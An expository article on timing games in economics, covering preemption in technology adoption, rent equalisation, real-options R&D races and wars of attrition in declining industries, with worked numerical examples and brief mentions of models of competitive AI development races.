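# Preemption and Stopping Times in Technology Races

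## Timing games and the terms they need

In game theory, a timing game is one in which each player chooses only when to act, and the payoffs depend on when and in what order the players act. Two firms deciding when to switch to a new production technology are in a timing game. So are two firms losing money in a market with room for only one, each hoping the other will leave. Park and Smith (2008), in *Caller Number Five and related timing games*, trace the study of such games to a 1949 conference on duels held by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In a duel, two people approach each other, their aim improves as the distance shrinks, and each must choose when to fire. In 1974 the biologist John Maynard Smith added the case of two animals that contest fallen prey until one gives up. Economists later used both the duel and the animal contest in models of innovation, price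 wars and declining industries. More recently, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, apply timing games to artificial intelligence, asking how far two firms will advance a technology that may destroy them both before they stop.

Much of this literature is about whether rivalry makes firms act sooner or later than they would alone, and by how much.

### Leader, follower and tie

The simplest version has two identical firms. Each can act once, at a date of its choosing, and cannot take the act back. The firm that acts first is the leader and the other is the follower. Three payoffs describe the game. L(t) is what a firm gets if it is the first to act, at date t. F(t) is what it gets if its rival is the first to act, at date t. M(t) is what each firm gets if both act at t. If firm 1 plans to act at t₁ and firm 2 at t₂, firm 1 ends up with

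- L(t₁) if t₁ < t₂,
- F(t₂) if t₂ < t₁,
- M(t₁) if t₁ = t₂.

Once the leader has acted, the follower has an ordinary one-firm problem and picks the best date that remains. The leader's payoff L and the follower's payoff F are therefore both functions of the leader's date alone. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) sets this out for two firms entering a market. If the leader enters in year 3 and the follower's best reply is to enter in year 7, L(3) includes four years of monopoly profit and the leader's profit from a shared market after that, and F(3) is the follower's profit from entering in year 7.

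Ties matter in timing games. *Continuous-time Games of Timing* (Laraki, Solan and Vieille, 2003) discusses a game in which two players can each grab the same dollar. A player who grabs it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0, but if both grab at once, both lose 1. Ties are less damaging in Smirnov and Wait's model because a coin toss picks one of the two firms and the other may reconsider.

A firm can choose when to enter by following a rule instead of fixing a calendar date in advance. If the rule uses only what the firm knows by then, the date it produces is a stopping time. "Enter on the first day that demand passes a given level" defines a stopping time, but "enter on the day before the crash" does not, because the firm would have to know the future to follow it. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, take stopping times as the players' basic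 strategies, so players can respond to news about the market as it arrives.

### When it pays to be first, and when it pays to be second

When a new technology gets cheaper every year, it is at first so expensive that no firm wants to adopt it first, and L lies below F. As the cost falls, L rises above F and stays there for a while, because the leader faces no competition at first. Each firm would like to wait until L peaks, but knows that its rival could adopt just before then, and so has a reason to move earlier than it would like. Moving early for this reason is called preemption. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that in a duopoly the threat of preemption can leave leader and follower with equal payoffs, a result known as rent equalisation.

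The payoffs follow a different pattern when two firms want to leave a market. Leaving discounting aside for now, suppose that each firm loses 1 a year while both stay, that a firm left alone earns 2 a year, and that the market closes in year 10. A firm that leaves first at date t has lost t, so L(t) = −t. Its rival has also lost t but earns 2 a year for the remaining 10 − t years, so F(t) = 20 − 3t. The two roles are worth 0 and 20 at the start, and −5 and 5 in year 5. Being second is better at every date before the close, but both roles lose value with each year of waiting. If both firms leave at date t, each gets L(t). Steg (2015), in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, gives a general version of this exit problem in which profits vary at random.

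Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, define it as a contest in which F exceeds L, F exceeds the payoff from a tie, and L falls over time. A player who expects the other to move therefore prefers to wait, while a player who has to move first prefers to do so at once. In the equilibria that economists study most, each player gives way at a random time, with a concession rate that keeps the other indifferent between waiting and giving way.

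Many games fit neither description. Park and Smith take their title from radio shows that give a prize to the caller with a certain number, where callers can lose by ringing too early or too late. Laraki and colleagues point out that even a declining market stops being a pure war of attrition if a lone survivor's profits rise and fall with the business cycle. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms choose between two dates for releasing an AI system that may prove unsafe. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market, but releasing late lets a firm learn from its rival's experience. Depending on the odds, both firms may rush, or each may wait for the other to release first. Firms in this model can withdraw an unsafe product, so a release is reversible. *General timing games with multiple players* (Matros, Smirnov and Wait, 2026) analyzes games with many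 unequal players.

### Stopping can mean adopting or halting

In a timing game, "stopping" means taking the action that a player has been waiting to take, whatever that action is. This makes it confusing to move between models. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, to stop is to adopt a technology, and in Smirnov and Wait's, it is to enter a market. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the same structure to the deployment of artificial general intelligence. In all three, a player who stops ends a wait and brings the technology into use.

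In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing its technology can never resume. It keeps the technology it has built and the profits from it, though its rival's further progress may reduce those profits. Continuing, rather than stopping, makes the technology more advanced.

So "too early" in one model can correspond to "too late" in the other. Smirnov and Wait note that under preemption the first firm enters much earlier than a monopolist would. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, no equilibrium ends before the point at which a monopolist would halt, and many end after it. Someone who fears that competition brings on a dangerous technology too fast should therefore look for early dates where firms are adopting and late dates where they are halting. Whether it is better to move first or second can also differ. The first adopter may gain a market to itself, but if the two firms in *Racing to Ruin*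 halt at different dates, the second to halt does better.

### Discounting, hazard and survival

Firms value near profits more than distant ones. With a discount rate r, a dollar received t years from now is worth exp(−rt) dollars today, and a profit flow of π dollars a year forever is worth π/r.

Modeling danger requires a second rate, the hazard rate λ, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Over a short interval dt, the probability of having survived so far shrinks by the fraction λdt. If λ is constant, compounding these losses gives a survival probability of exp(−λt) at time t. At a hazard of 5% a year, the chance of surviving ten years is exp(−0.5), or about 61%. This is higher than the 50% left after subtracting five percentage points ten times, because each year's risk applies only to the cases that survived the earlier years.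 If the hazard changes over time, the total hazard accumulated up to date t replaces λt in the formula.

A firm that would lose everything in a disaster multiplies a profit at date t by both factors, exp(−(r + λ)t), for as long as the hazard lasts. How long it lasts depends on the model. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard depends on the frontier, the most advanced technology any firm has reached, and disappears only when both firms have halted. If, for simplicity, the hazard stays at 5% a year while either firm is developing, the chance that no disaster ever comes is 61% when both firms halt after ten years. It falls to 37% if one of them continues for another ten years, and the firm that halted bears the extra risk too.

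### Nash equilibrium and the empty threat

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. In games that unfold over time, some rather strange plans pass this test. Take a market with room for one adopter. Firm A can adopt at date 1 or never. Firm B cannot be ready before date 2. It sees what A has done, and then adopts or stays out for good. The payoffs, with A's first in each pair, are these:

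| | B adopts at date 2 | B never adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts at date 1** | −1, −1 | 3, 0 |
| **A never adopts** | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose B plans to adopt at date 2 whatever A does. A would then lose 1 by adopting and nothing by staying out, so A stays out and B earns 3. Neither firm gains by changing its plan alone, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. But it rests on a threat that B would have no reason to carry out. If A adopted anyway, B would get −1 by adopting at date 2 and 0 by staying out, so it would stay out. B's plan is optimal in the equilibrium only because A stays out and B never has to carry out the threat.

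Backward induction solves the game from its last date to its first, and it eliminates the threat. At date 2, B stays out if A has adopted and adopts if A has not. A foresees this at date 1 and adopts, because adopting yields 3 and waiting yields 0. These plans form the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's plan is optimal after every history, including histories that would not occur if the players followed their plans. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of a dangerous race, uses an equivalent definition, which requires that after every feasible history, no firm can raise its payoff from then on by switching to a different strategy.

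Empty threats also occur in wars of attrition. Hendricks and colleagues describe a player who gives way at once, despite preferring to wait to the end, because the rival plans to move at a later date, when even the follower's payoff will be poor. This can be a Nash equilibrium, but it is not subgame perfect.

The requirement to be optimal after every history makes plans longer than one might think. A firm that intends to halt in year 3 still needs a plan for year 4, since what its rival does in year 3 may depend on what would happen if the firm failed to halt. Laraki and colleagues therefore have each player specify a strategy for the game starting at every possible date. (When time is continuous there is no "next" moment after a given one, and strategies need more careful definition.)

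Whether to require subgame perfection depends on what firms can observe and whether they can revise their plans. If B had to fix its date irrevocably at the start, "B adopts and A stays out" would be a sensible outcome. Economists call a Nash equilibrium in which firms fix their dates this way, and so cannot respond to each other, a precommitment equilibrium. In the older vocabulary of duels, games are "silent" if players commit to their dates in advance and "noisy" if they can react to what they observe. Park and Smith suggest film releases and entry into high-tech markets as examples of silent games, because firms must choose their timing well before the event.

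### Two meanings of "spread"

The spread in stopping dates can refer to two quantities. The first is the gap between the firms' stopping dates within a single equilibrium. If one firm stops in year 3 and the other in year 9, the spread is six years. Fudenberg and Koh use the word in this sense, calling an outcome "spread" if the firms stop at different dates and "bunched" if they stop together.

The other is the range of dates across all equilibria of the same game. In the scaling race in *Racing to Ruin*, the final frontier, and so the date of the last halt, must lie between a floor and a ceiling in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

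A large gap does not imply a large range, or the reverse. Fudenberg and Tirole's adoption game can have a continuum of equilibria in which both firms adopt on the same day, with a different day in each. The gap is then zero in each equilibrium, but the theory does not determine which day the firms choose. A game whose only equilibrium has one firm adopting in year 3 and the other in year 9 has a gap of six years and no range. An observer can measure the gap from a single completed race but needs the model to find the range, because the firms play only one of the possible equilibria.

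## Why the first mover acts too early

Firms can take many years to adopt a new technology, even a profitable one. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a steelmaking process that dates from 1949 but was not adopted by a major American producer until 1964. In 1968 the process still accounted for only 12.2% of the country's steel capacity. Firms may adopt at different dates because they differ in size, skill or information, but Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, showed that two identical firms may also do so, even if both know exactly what the technology is worth.

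### When firms fix their dates in advance

In Reinganum's model, two firms sell in the same market when someone announces an innovation that cuts production costs. The price of adopting it falls over time, but ever more slowly. A firm that waits pays less but gives up profit in the meantime. Both firms precommit to their adoption dates. Hoppe notes that this is equivalent to assuming that neither firm ever learns of its rival's adoption.

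Suppose that adopting at date t costs 20·exp(−0.15t), with t in years, and that the discount rate r is 0.05. A firm earns nothing before it adopts, 1 a year while it is the only adopter, and 0.4 a year once both firms have adopted.

A firm should adopt when the saving from a little more delay no longer exceeds the profit it would miss. If the current cost is C, delay saves 0.05C a year in interest and 0.15C a year through the falling price, or 0.2C in total. The best dates follow from this:

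- The first adopter gains 1 a year, so it adopts when 0.2C = 1. The cost is then 5, and the date is ln(4)/0.15 = 9.24.
- The second adopter gains only 0.4 a year, so it adopts when 0.2C = 0.4. The cost is then 2, and the date is ln(10)/0.15 = 15.35.

The firms cannot settle on a common adoption date. If both planned to adopt on the same day, 0.2C would have to be at least 1, or one of them would gain by adopting earlier and having the market to itself for a while. But 0.2C would also have to be at most 0.4, or one of them would gain by adopting later. No cost C satisfies both conditions. The dates differ because adoption is worth less to the second firm than to the first. *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* (Reinganum, 1981) shows that the same logic spreads out adoption dates among any number of firms.

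The earlier firm earns more. Discounted to the start, its profits as sole adopter are worth 3.32 and its later profits from the shared market are worth 3.71. Adoption costs it 3.15, which leaves 3.88. The later firm gets the same 3.71 from the shared market and pays 0.93, which leaves 2.78.

The later firm would like to swap places, but it can't do so by changing only its own date. If it moved to just before 9.24, its rival would still adopt at 9.24, because that date is fixed. The two would then share the market almost from the beginning, and each would get about 1.89. The pair of dates is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is the same pair with the firms' roles reversed.

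### When firms can respond

This equilibrium requires the earlier firm to adopt at 9.24 even if its rival has just adopted. But if it saw its rival adopt at 9.2, it would do better to wait until 15.35, because adoption would then bring it 0.4 a year instead of 1. Its threat to adopt at 9.24 regardless is therefore not credible, and Steg and Thijssen (2015) point out in *Quick or Persistent?* that Reinganum's strategies are not subgame perfect for this reason.

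Fudenberg and Tirole took the same model and let firms observe each other and respond at once. The firm that adopts first, at any date before 15.35, can now count on being alone until 15.35. Its payoff is

L(t) = 20·exp(−0.05t) − 20·exp(−0.2t) − 5.57.

The first term is the value of earning 1 a year forever from date t, the second is the discounted cost of adoption, and 5.57 is the value of the profit the leader loses when the follower adopts. The follower's payoff F(t) is 2.78 for every t up to 15.35, because in this example the follower earns nothing before it adopts and always adopts at the same date.

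| Date of first adoption | Cost at that date | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.98 | 1.82 | 2.78 |
| 5.20 | 9.16 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 6 | 8.13 | 3.22 | 2.78 |
| 8 | 6.02 | 3.80 | 2.78 |
| 9.24 | 5.00 | 3.88 | 2.78 |
| 12 | 3.31 | 3.59 | 2.78 |
| 15.35 | 2.00 | 2.78 | 2.78 |

Both firms would like to lead at 9.24. If one of them plans to, the other can adopt slightly earlier and get almost 3.88 instead of 2.78. The first firm can foresee this and plan to move earlier still. By year 8, leading is worth 3.80, so undercutting still pays, and at year 6 it still pays, though by less. It stops paying at the date when L(t) = F(t), which means

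exp(−0.05t) − exp(−0.2t) = 0.4177.

The earliest solution is t = 5.20. Before then, a firm would rather let its rival lead. One firm therefore adopts at 5.20 and the other follows at 15.35. If both adopted at 5.20, each would lose 0.90, but in Fudenberg and Tirole's equilibrium the firms randomize so that they avoid a tie and each has an even chance of leading.

This is rent equalisation, and in the example it makes neither firm better off. The follower gets the same 2.78 as under precommitment, while the leader's payoff drops from 3.88 to 2.78. By adopting about four years earlier, the leader adds 2.82 to the value of its time alone in the market but 3.91 to its discounted adoption cost. It loses the whole advantage of leading by buying the technology while it is still expensive. Customers may still benefit from getting the technology sooner, which the calculation does not include.

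Preemption widens the gap between the two adoptions from 6.11 years to 10.15. It brings forward only the first adoption, because once the leader has adopted, the follower has nobody left to preempt and weighs 0.4 a year against the falling cost as before. So a ten-year gap between two firms' adoptions does not show that competition between them was weak.

A firm with no rival would also adopt at 9.24, since it too would gain 1 a year. So in this example, rivalry does not hasten the first adoption when dates are fixed in advance. The first adoption comes too early, from the firms' point of view, only when each must worry about what the other will do next. Steg and Thijssen compare the difference between these two cases to that between Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities, and Bertrand competition, in which they undercut each other's prices.

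How early the leader moves depends on the follower's payoff. If the market had room for only one adopter, the follower would get nothing, and each firm would try to adopt before the other until leading was worth nothing too. In the example, this happens at date 0, when the cost of 20 equals the value of earning 1 a year forever. Anything that raises the follower's payoff delays the first adoption.

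A firm that can commit to a date when its rival cannot is in a strong position. *To Commit or Not to Commit in Product-Innovation Timing Games* (Sun, 2025) compares games in which both firms, neither firm or only one firm can fix its date of entry. In the adoption example, one firm's commitment is enough to stop the undercutting. If firm A signs an unbreakable contract to adopt at 9.24, firm B can get at most 1.89 by adopting earlier, because A will still adopt at 9.24. B does better by following at 15.35, which gives it 2.78, while A gets 3.88. But the contract must bind A even if B adopts first, which is when A would most like to be released.

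### When firms adopt together and late

Preemption is not always the only equilibrium. Fudenberg and Tirole also showed that if the gain from leading is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt on the same late date. M is each firm's payoff when both adopt together. If the peak of M is at least as high as the peak of L, the payoff from leading, neither firm gains by adopting first, so late joint adoption is an equilibrium.

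In the example, the condition fails. Two firms that adopt together each gain 0.4 a year, so their best common adoption date is 15.35, which gives each firm 2.78. A firm that adopted alone at 9.24 would get 3.88. Its rival would not respond for another six years, because a firm without the technology earns nothing whether or not its rival has it.

Reinganum's original model differs on this point. As Hoppe sets it out, firms already earn profits before the innovation, and one firm's adoption reduces the other's profits. Suppose each firm earns 0.5 a year from an old product, but earns nothing from it if only its rival has adopted. A sole adopter earns 1.5 a year, two adopters earn 0.9 each, and the costs and discount rate are the same as before. The first adopter still gains 1 a year, and joint adoption still brings each firm an extra 0.4. But a firm left behind now gains 0.9 a year by catching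 up, so it adopts at 9.94 years. A leader that adopts at 9.24 years is therefore alone for only about eight months.

This reverses the comparison. Leading at 9.24 is worth 12.15, including the old profits, while adopting together at 15.35 is worth 12.78. Any common adoption date from 10.02 to 15.35 is now an equilibrium, and both firms prefer the latest. The preemption equilibrium also exists. In it, the first firm adopts at 3.89 and each firm gets 9.98, slightly less than the 10 each would have earned if nobody had invented the technology.

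Fudenberg and Tirole argue that if one equilibrium is better for both firms, we should expect them to settle on it. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) casts doubt on this by studying the same game with adoption possible only at separate dates, such as the first of each month. A firm can then adopt a month before the agreed date and have the market to itself until the next month. Its rival, expecting this, would plan to adopt a month before that, and the agreement unravels. Late joint adoption is not an equilibrium however short the interval between dates, and the only symmetric equilibrium approaches preemption as the interval shrinks. Firms can sustain late adoption only if they can respond to each other with no delay, or if they pass up very small gains.

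### When the value of the prize is uncertain

So far, both firms have known exactly how the cost would fall and what adoption would earn. If the value of an investment fluctuates and the investment cannot be undone, waiting has a further advantage, because the firm can invest if the value rises and stay out if it falls. Economists call the right to make such an investment a real option, by analogy with a financial option to buy a share at a set price. The more the value fluctuates, the more it is worth keeping the option open, but a rival may invest first while the firm waits.

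*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) combines these two forces in one model. Two firms can each start a research project by paying a fixed cost K. Whoever makes the discovery first wins a patent, and the other gets nothing. The patent's value, V, moves randomly and continuously. Each firm picks a trigger level of V at which it will start research, rather than a date.

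Once a firm starts research, it makes the discovery at a constant hazard rate λ, so the research may take any length of time. The rate does not rise with experience or depend on whether the other firm is also at work, and the two firms' chances are independent. A firm that starts first may therefore succeed before its rival begins, but if it has not, both are equally likely to win from then on.

If V has no tendency to rise or fall, a research project is worth λV/(r + λ) to a firm working alone. Its value falls to λV/(r + 2λ) once a rival also starts research, because the rival may win the patent first. With r at 5% and λ at 2% a year, the project is worth 29% of the patent's value to a firm working alone and 22% to each of two competing firms.

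The rival's hazard rate makes the follower's project less valuable, which is a reason to start later. But it also makes waiting less attractive, since the leader might win the patent in the meantime, and this is a reason to start sooner. The second effect shortens the time the leader has as the only firm doing research. Weeds explains that a firm that starts research in effect chooses when the patent race begins, and it may prefer that the race begin later. She likens the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack for most of the way because the first to break away sets off the sprint.

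Which force wins depends on the numbers. Keep r at 5% and λ at 2%, let V have no trend, and measure the triggers as multiples of K. Weeds's formulas then give the following results for two levels of volatility, the standard deviation of the patent's proportional change in value over a year:

| Volatility | One firm with no rival starts at | Outcome with two firms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.5 | One starts at 4.9, the other at 7.6 |
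| 50% | 14.9 | Both can wait until 19.2 |

At 20%, the result resembles the adoption example. Leading is worth more than waiting together over part of the range, so each firm tries to start before the other until leading and following are worth the same. The first project therefore begins at a lower patent value than a lone firm would require. At 50%, leading is never worth more than waiting for the best joint trigger, and rivalry delays research past the point where a lone firm would begin.

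Mutual delay also lasts longer than it would if the two firms planned together and shared the proceeds. Weeds shows that they would then start one project before V reached the joint trigger and hold the other back until later. Without such an agreement, neither firm starts first, because each fears that the other will respond by starting its own project. When they do move, they start both projects at once, which is more research than a joint plan would call for at that point.

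In Weeds's numerical results, mutual delay becomes more likely as volatility or the discount rate rises, or as the hazard rate of discovery falls. When she varies the discount rate or the hazard rate, she adjusts other quantities so that, for instance, slower discovery does not also make research less valuable. A low hazard rate favors delay because a firm with a head start is unlikely to gain much from it. If discovery instead follows investment almost immediately, the first firm invests as soon as the patent is worth what the research costs, and the option to wait has no value.

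As in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, delay is one equilibrium among several. With volatility at 50%, there is still a preemption equilibrium in which one firm starts when V is only 9.8 times K. Weeds selects mutual delay because both firms prefer it, so her prediction of delay depends on that selection rule. A firm that doubts that its rival will wait has a reason to start early, even when both would gain by waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adapts her framework to artificial general intelligence and reaches a very different conclusion about delay.

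Uncertainty can also make it better to be second. In Hoppe's own model, nobody knows whether a new technology works until one firm has adopted it, and the follower then adopts only if it works. Suppose the technology in the original adoption example works with probability q. If q is 0.8, firms still preempt each other, but the first adoption comes at about year 8.0 instead of year 5.20. If q is below about 0.69, each firm would rather follow, because leading is worth less even at the best date. At 0.65, for instance, a leader would choose year 12.1 and expect a payoff of 1.70, while its follower could expect 1.81.

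## Why each side waits for the other to give way

When each firm would rather follow than lead, the race to be first becomes a waiting contest. Biologists studied this problem before economists did. Male deer lock antlers and push, and the stronger one wins, but many other animals only display, without contact, until one leaves. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, asked how long an animal should keep displaying if the winner is the one that continues longer.

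### The concession rate

Suppose two contestants compete for a prize worth 10 to each of them, and each loses 1 for every period they wait. If one gives way after 3 periods, the winner gets 7 and the loser gets −3.

No fixed waiting time can become standard behavior in this contest. If everyone planned to wait exactly 3 periods and chance decided ties, each contestant would expect a payoff of 5 − 3 = 2, but anyone who waited a moment longer would win every time and get 7. If everyone planned to wait 20 periods, each would expect to lose 15 and would do better to leave at once.

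Contestants therefore have to be unpredictable, and indifference determines how unpredictable. Let v be the prize, c the cost of waiting per period and h the hazard rate at which the rival gives way. Over a short interval dt, staying costs c·dt and wins the prize with probability h·dt. A contestant will randomize between staying and leaving only if the two are equally good, which means

c·dt = v·h·dt, so h = c/v.

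Each side's concession rate equals its cost of waiting per period divided by the value of the prize. In the example, this is 0.1 per period. Either side can end the contest by conceding, so the contest ends at a rate of 0.2 per period and lasts 5 periods on average. Each side has an even chance of winning, worth 5, and spends an average of 5 on waiting, so its expected gain is zero. Together, the two sides spend as much on average as the prize is worth.

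Some contests last much longer. In 13.5% of all contests, both sides are still waiting after 10 periods, when each has spent the full value of the prize. Continuing is not a mistake even then, because the 10 is gone either way and the next period offers the same odds as the first.

Maynard Smith found this distribution by looking for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare mutant can beat once the whole population follows it. The distribution can arise either because each animal varies its waiting time from contest to contest or because different animals have different fixed times in the same proportions. He predicted that contests would vary greatly in length and that an animal's display would not reveal how long it meant to go on, because a rival could exploit that. Simpson's 1968 observations of Siamese fighting fish agreed fairly well with both predictions.

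Maynard Smith argued that v measures the advantage of winning over losing. A bird that loses a territory can nest elsewhere, so the prize is only the difference between the two sites. An expected gain of zero therefore doesn't mean that animals competing over food burn all the energy they win.

For firms, that difference is F − L, and the cost of waiting is the rate at which L falls. If a firm would receive something for giving way, such as the sale value of its plant, the cost includes the interest it forgoes by waiting. The general concession rate is

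−L′(t)/(F(t) − L(t)).

In the earlier example of two firms in a market that closes in year 10, L(t) was −t and F(t) was 20 − 3t. The prize shrinks from 20 at the start to 10 in year 5, so each firm's concession rate rises from 0.05 to 0.1 a year. The rate grows without limit as the closing date approaches.

### The other equilibria

In *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson characterize all the Nash equilibrium outcomes of such contests, for contestants who may differ and for payoffs of almost any shape. In some equilibria, one side gives way at once with certainty, or both wait until the end of the game. In others, both sides randomize as above, except that one of them may also give way at the start with positive probability. They cannot both do so, because each would then gain by waiting an instant to see whether the other gives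 way.

That starting probability can take any value below 1, so where there is one randomized equilibrium there is a continuum of them. If the contestants in the example are A and B, and A is the one who may leave at the start, the results are:

| Probability that A leaves at once | Average length in periods | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
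| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The symmetric equilibrium in the first row is the most wasteful. In the last row nobody wastes anything, though B takes the whole prize. A gets nothing in any row, so it has no reason to resist the outcome that is best for B.

In equilibrium, no contestant waits for a while and then leaves for certain at some date partway through. If B knew that A would leave in period 6, B would not give way just before then. Waiting would leave A worse off and A would still lose, so A would do better to leave at the start.

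When contestants value the prize differently, a randomized equilibrium can, oddly, favor the one who values it less. In *Wars of Attrition*, Levin (2004) gives an example in which waiting costs 1 per period and the prize is worth 5 to one player and 10 to the other. Each player must concede at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving way. The player with the smaller prize therefore concedes at a rate of 1/10 per period and the player with the larger prize at 1/5, so the player with the smaller prize wins two times out of three. Levin suggests that it may be more realistic for the player with the smaller prize to drop out immediately.

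### Why subgame perfection does not choose

A threat never to give way can be credible even under subgame perfection, which rules out empty threats. Suppose that A plans to leave at every moment and B plans never to leave. If A unexpectedly stays, B still expects A to leave in the next instant, so B loses almost nothing by waiting. A can do no better than leave now, because B will never leave. Both plans are therefore optimal after every history, and the same is true with the roles reversed. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls such a threat "completely costless", because the player who makes it always expects the rival to leave in the next instant.

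The randomized equilibria are also subgame perfect. Hendricks and colleagues point out that when both sides randomize, there is some chance that the game continues to any given date before the end. Each side's plan must therefore already be optimal at each of those dates.

Maynard Smith showed that animals could settle who gives way by using any difference they both recognize, such as which arrived first, even if it has no effect on who would win a long contest. The rule "stay if you were first, leave if you were second" is then evolutionarily stable, and random waiting no longer is. He cites an experiment by Kummer on hamadryas baboons, in which a male who had watched another male form a bond with a female did not challenge him for her. When Kummer reversed the two males' roles with a different female, the first arrival again kept her. The opposite convention would be just as stable in the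 model, so the theory predicts that some convention may emerge but not which one.

### Firms of different size

A difference between the sides that affects their payoffs can select an equilibrium without any convention. In *Exit*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) study a declining industry whose firms have the same unit costs but different market shares. Each firm must either produce at full capacity or close, and the firms know each other's costs and sizes. In the unique perfect equilibrium, the largest firm leaves first.

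For example, suppose a large firm produces 6 units a year and a small one produces 2, both at a cost of 5 per unit. The price in year t is 20 − t minus total output, and the firms do not discount future profits.

- Together, the firms cover their costs until year 7.
- Alone, the large firm would cover its costs until year 9.
- Alone, the small firm would cover its costs until year 13, because it puts less on the market and so gets a higher price.

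The large firm will leave by year 9 even if it has the market to itself. So if the small firm stays on from year 7, it will lose at most 4 over two years and then earn 16 between years 9 and 13. The large firm foresees this and leaves in year 7, as soon as losses begin. To drive the small firm out, it would have to threaten to stay until at least year 10, when it would be losing money even as a monopolist. Subgame perfection does eliminate the threat here, because the market's decline gives each firm a date after which it would lose money even without a rival.

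Lower costs can save the large firm, but Ghemawat and Nalebuff's numerical examples suggest that the advantage must be surprisingly big. In the example above, the large firm would need a unit cost below 2, while the small firm's is 5. At exactly 2, the large firm could cover its costs until year 10 with the small firm still in the market, and the small firm would lose as much by waiting until then as it could earn afterwards.

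The result also depends on firms having only two options, full production or closure. In *The Devolution of Declining Industries*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1990) let firms adjust capacity gradually. Large firms still give way first, but by shrinking to the size of their smaller rivals.

Differences between firms can also rule out randomized equilibria in other settings. In *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022) found that none survive if profits during the contest fluctuate randomly, the firms would receive different amounts on leaving, and strategies depend only on current conditions. The point is still disputed. In *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, Decamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti constructed an equilibrium of a standard exit model in which unequal firms randomize and fight a costly contest.

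### Doubt about the rival's costs

Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, assume that each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's. As time passes, each firm grows more pessimistic about its chances of outlasting the other, because a rival with high costs would probably have left already.

With this kind of doubt, firms no longer need to randomize. Each has a definite date at which it will leave, and only its rival finds that date unpredictable. Because only the ratio of prize to cost matters to a firm, the calculation is the same if the doubt is about the prize. Suppose that waiting costs 1 and that each firm's prize is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20. If both firms follow the same rule, a firm with prize v leaves at the date T(v) at which outlasting slightly stronger rivals just stops being worth the cost. Levin derives the condition, which in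 this case is

T′(v) = v/(20 − v), so T(v) = 20·ln(20/(20 − v)) − v.

A firm with a prize of 5 leaves after 0.75 periods, a firm with a prize of 10 after 3.86, and a firm with a prize of 15 after 12.73. The firm with less to gain, or equivalently with higher costs, leaves first. On average the contest lasts 3.33 periods and the two firms together spend 6.67, which is half of what the prize is worth to the average winner. That is still a large waste, but it is less than the full value of the prize, and the prize goes to the firm that values it more.

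Private information alone does not produce a single prediction. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found a continuum of equilibria in which one side is more aggressive than the other, even if they do not differ in any way that affects payoffs. Fudenberg and Tirole get a unique equilibrium by also assuming some chance that a firm's costs are so low that it would stay forever, whatever its rival did.

Planning to fight forever is dangerous because the rival might be a firm that never leaves. Levin analyzes this risk in a simpler model where the players know each other's prizes but each has a small chance of being a type that never quits. If a player stays past the time when any ordinary player would have left, an ordinary opponent has no reason to keep waiting. The time by which every ordinary player would have left must therefore be the same for both sides.

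Suppose the prizes are again 5 and 10, and each player has a 1% chance of being a type that never quits. At the concession rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the player with the smaller prize would take 46 periods to reach the point where only that type remained, and the other player would take 23. The two dates can match only if the player with the smaller prize leaves at the very start with a probability of 90%. If the chance of a player who never quits is 0.1%, that probability rises to 97%. A small doubt about whether the other side will ever quit thus reverses the odd prediction that the player who wants the prize less usually wins.

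Which side gives way first depends on how strong each appears to be. *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025) studies contests with a deadline in which only each side knows how much it values the prize. The side that looks weaker beforehand gives way quickly, and instantly as the deadline becomes infinitely distant, though it may actually value the prize more. Myatt concluded in his 2005 paper that the war of attrition cannot, on its own, explain long delays between sides that are visibly unequal. In his examples, fighting occurs when the two sides look nearly alike or when the chance of being stuck in the contest is more than negligible.

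Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) prove in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* that adding players who fight forever singles out one equilibrium only if the prize's possible value has an upper limit. Economists often use distributions of the prize's value that have no such limit, and for those the continuum of equilibria remains.

### More than two contestants

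With several contestants, the outcome depends on whether a contestant's costs stop when it leaves. *The Generalized War of Attrition* (Klemperer and Bulow, 1999) studies N + K firms with private valuations competing for N prizes. If firms pay nothing after they leave, as when too many firms share a market, the K − 1 firms with the lowest valuations drop out at once. With a single prize, the two remaining firms then fight an ordinary war of attrition.

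When five firms compete for one prize, a firm about to leave while the eventual winner and three weaker firms remain cannot win in the next moment, because several others would have to leave first. Staying longer costs it money and gains it nothing, so it leaves earlier. Every firm in that position reasons the same way, so the early part of the contest disappears. The firms still leave in order of valuation, although none can observe the others' valuations.

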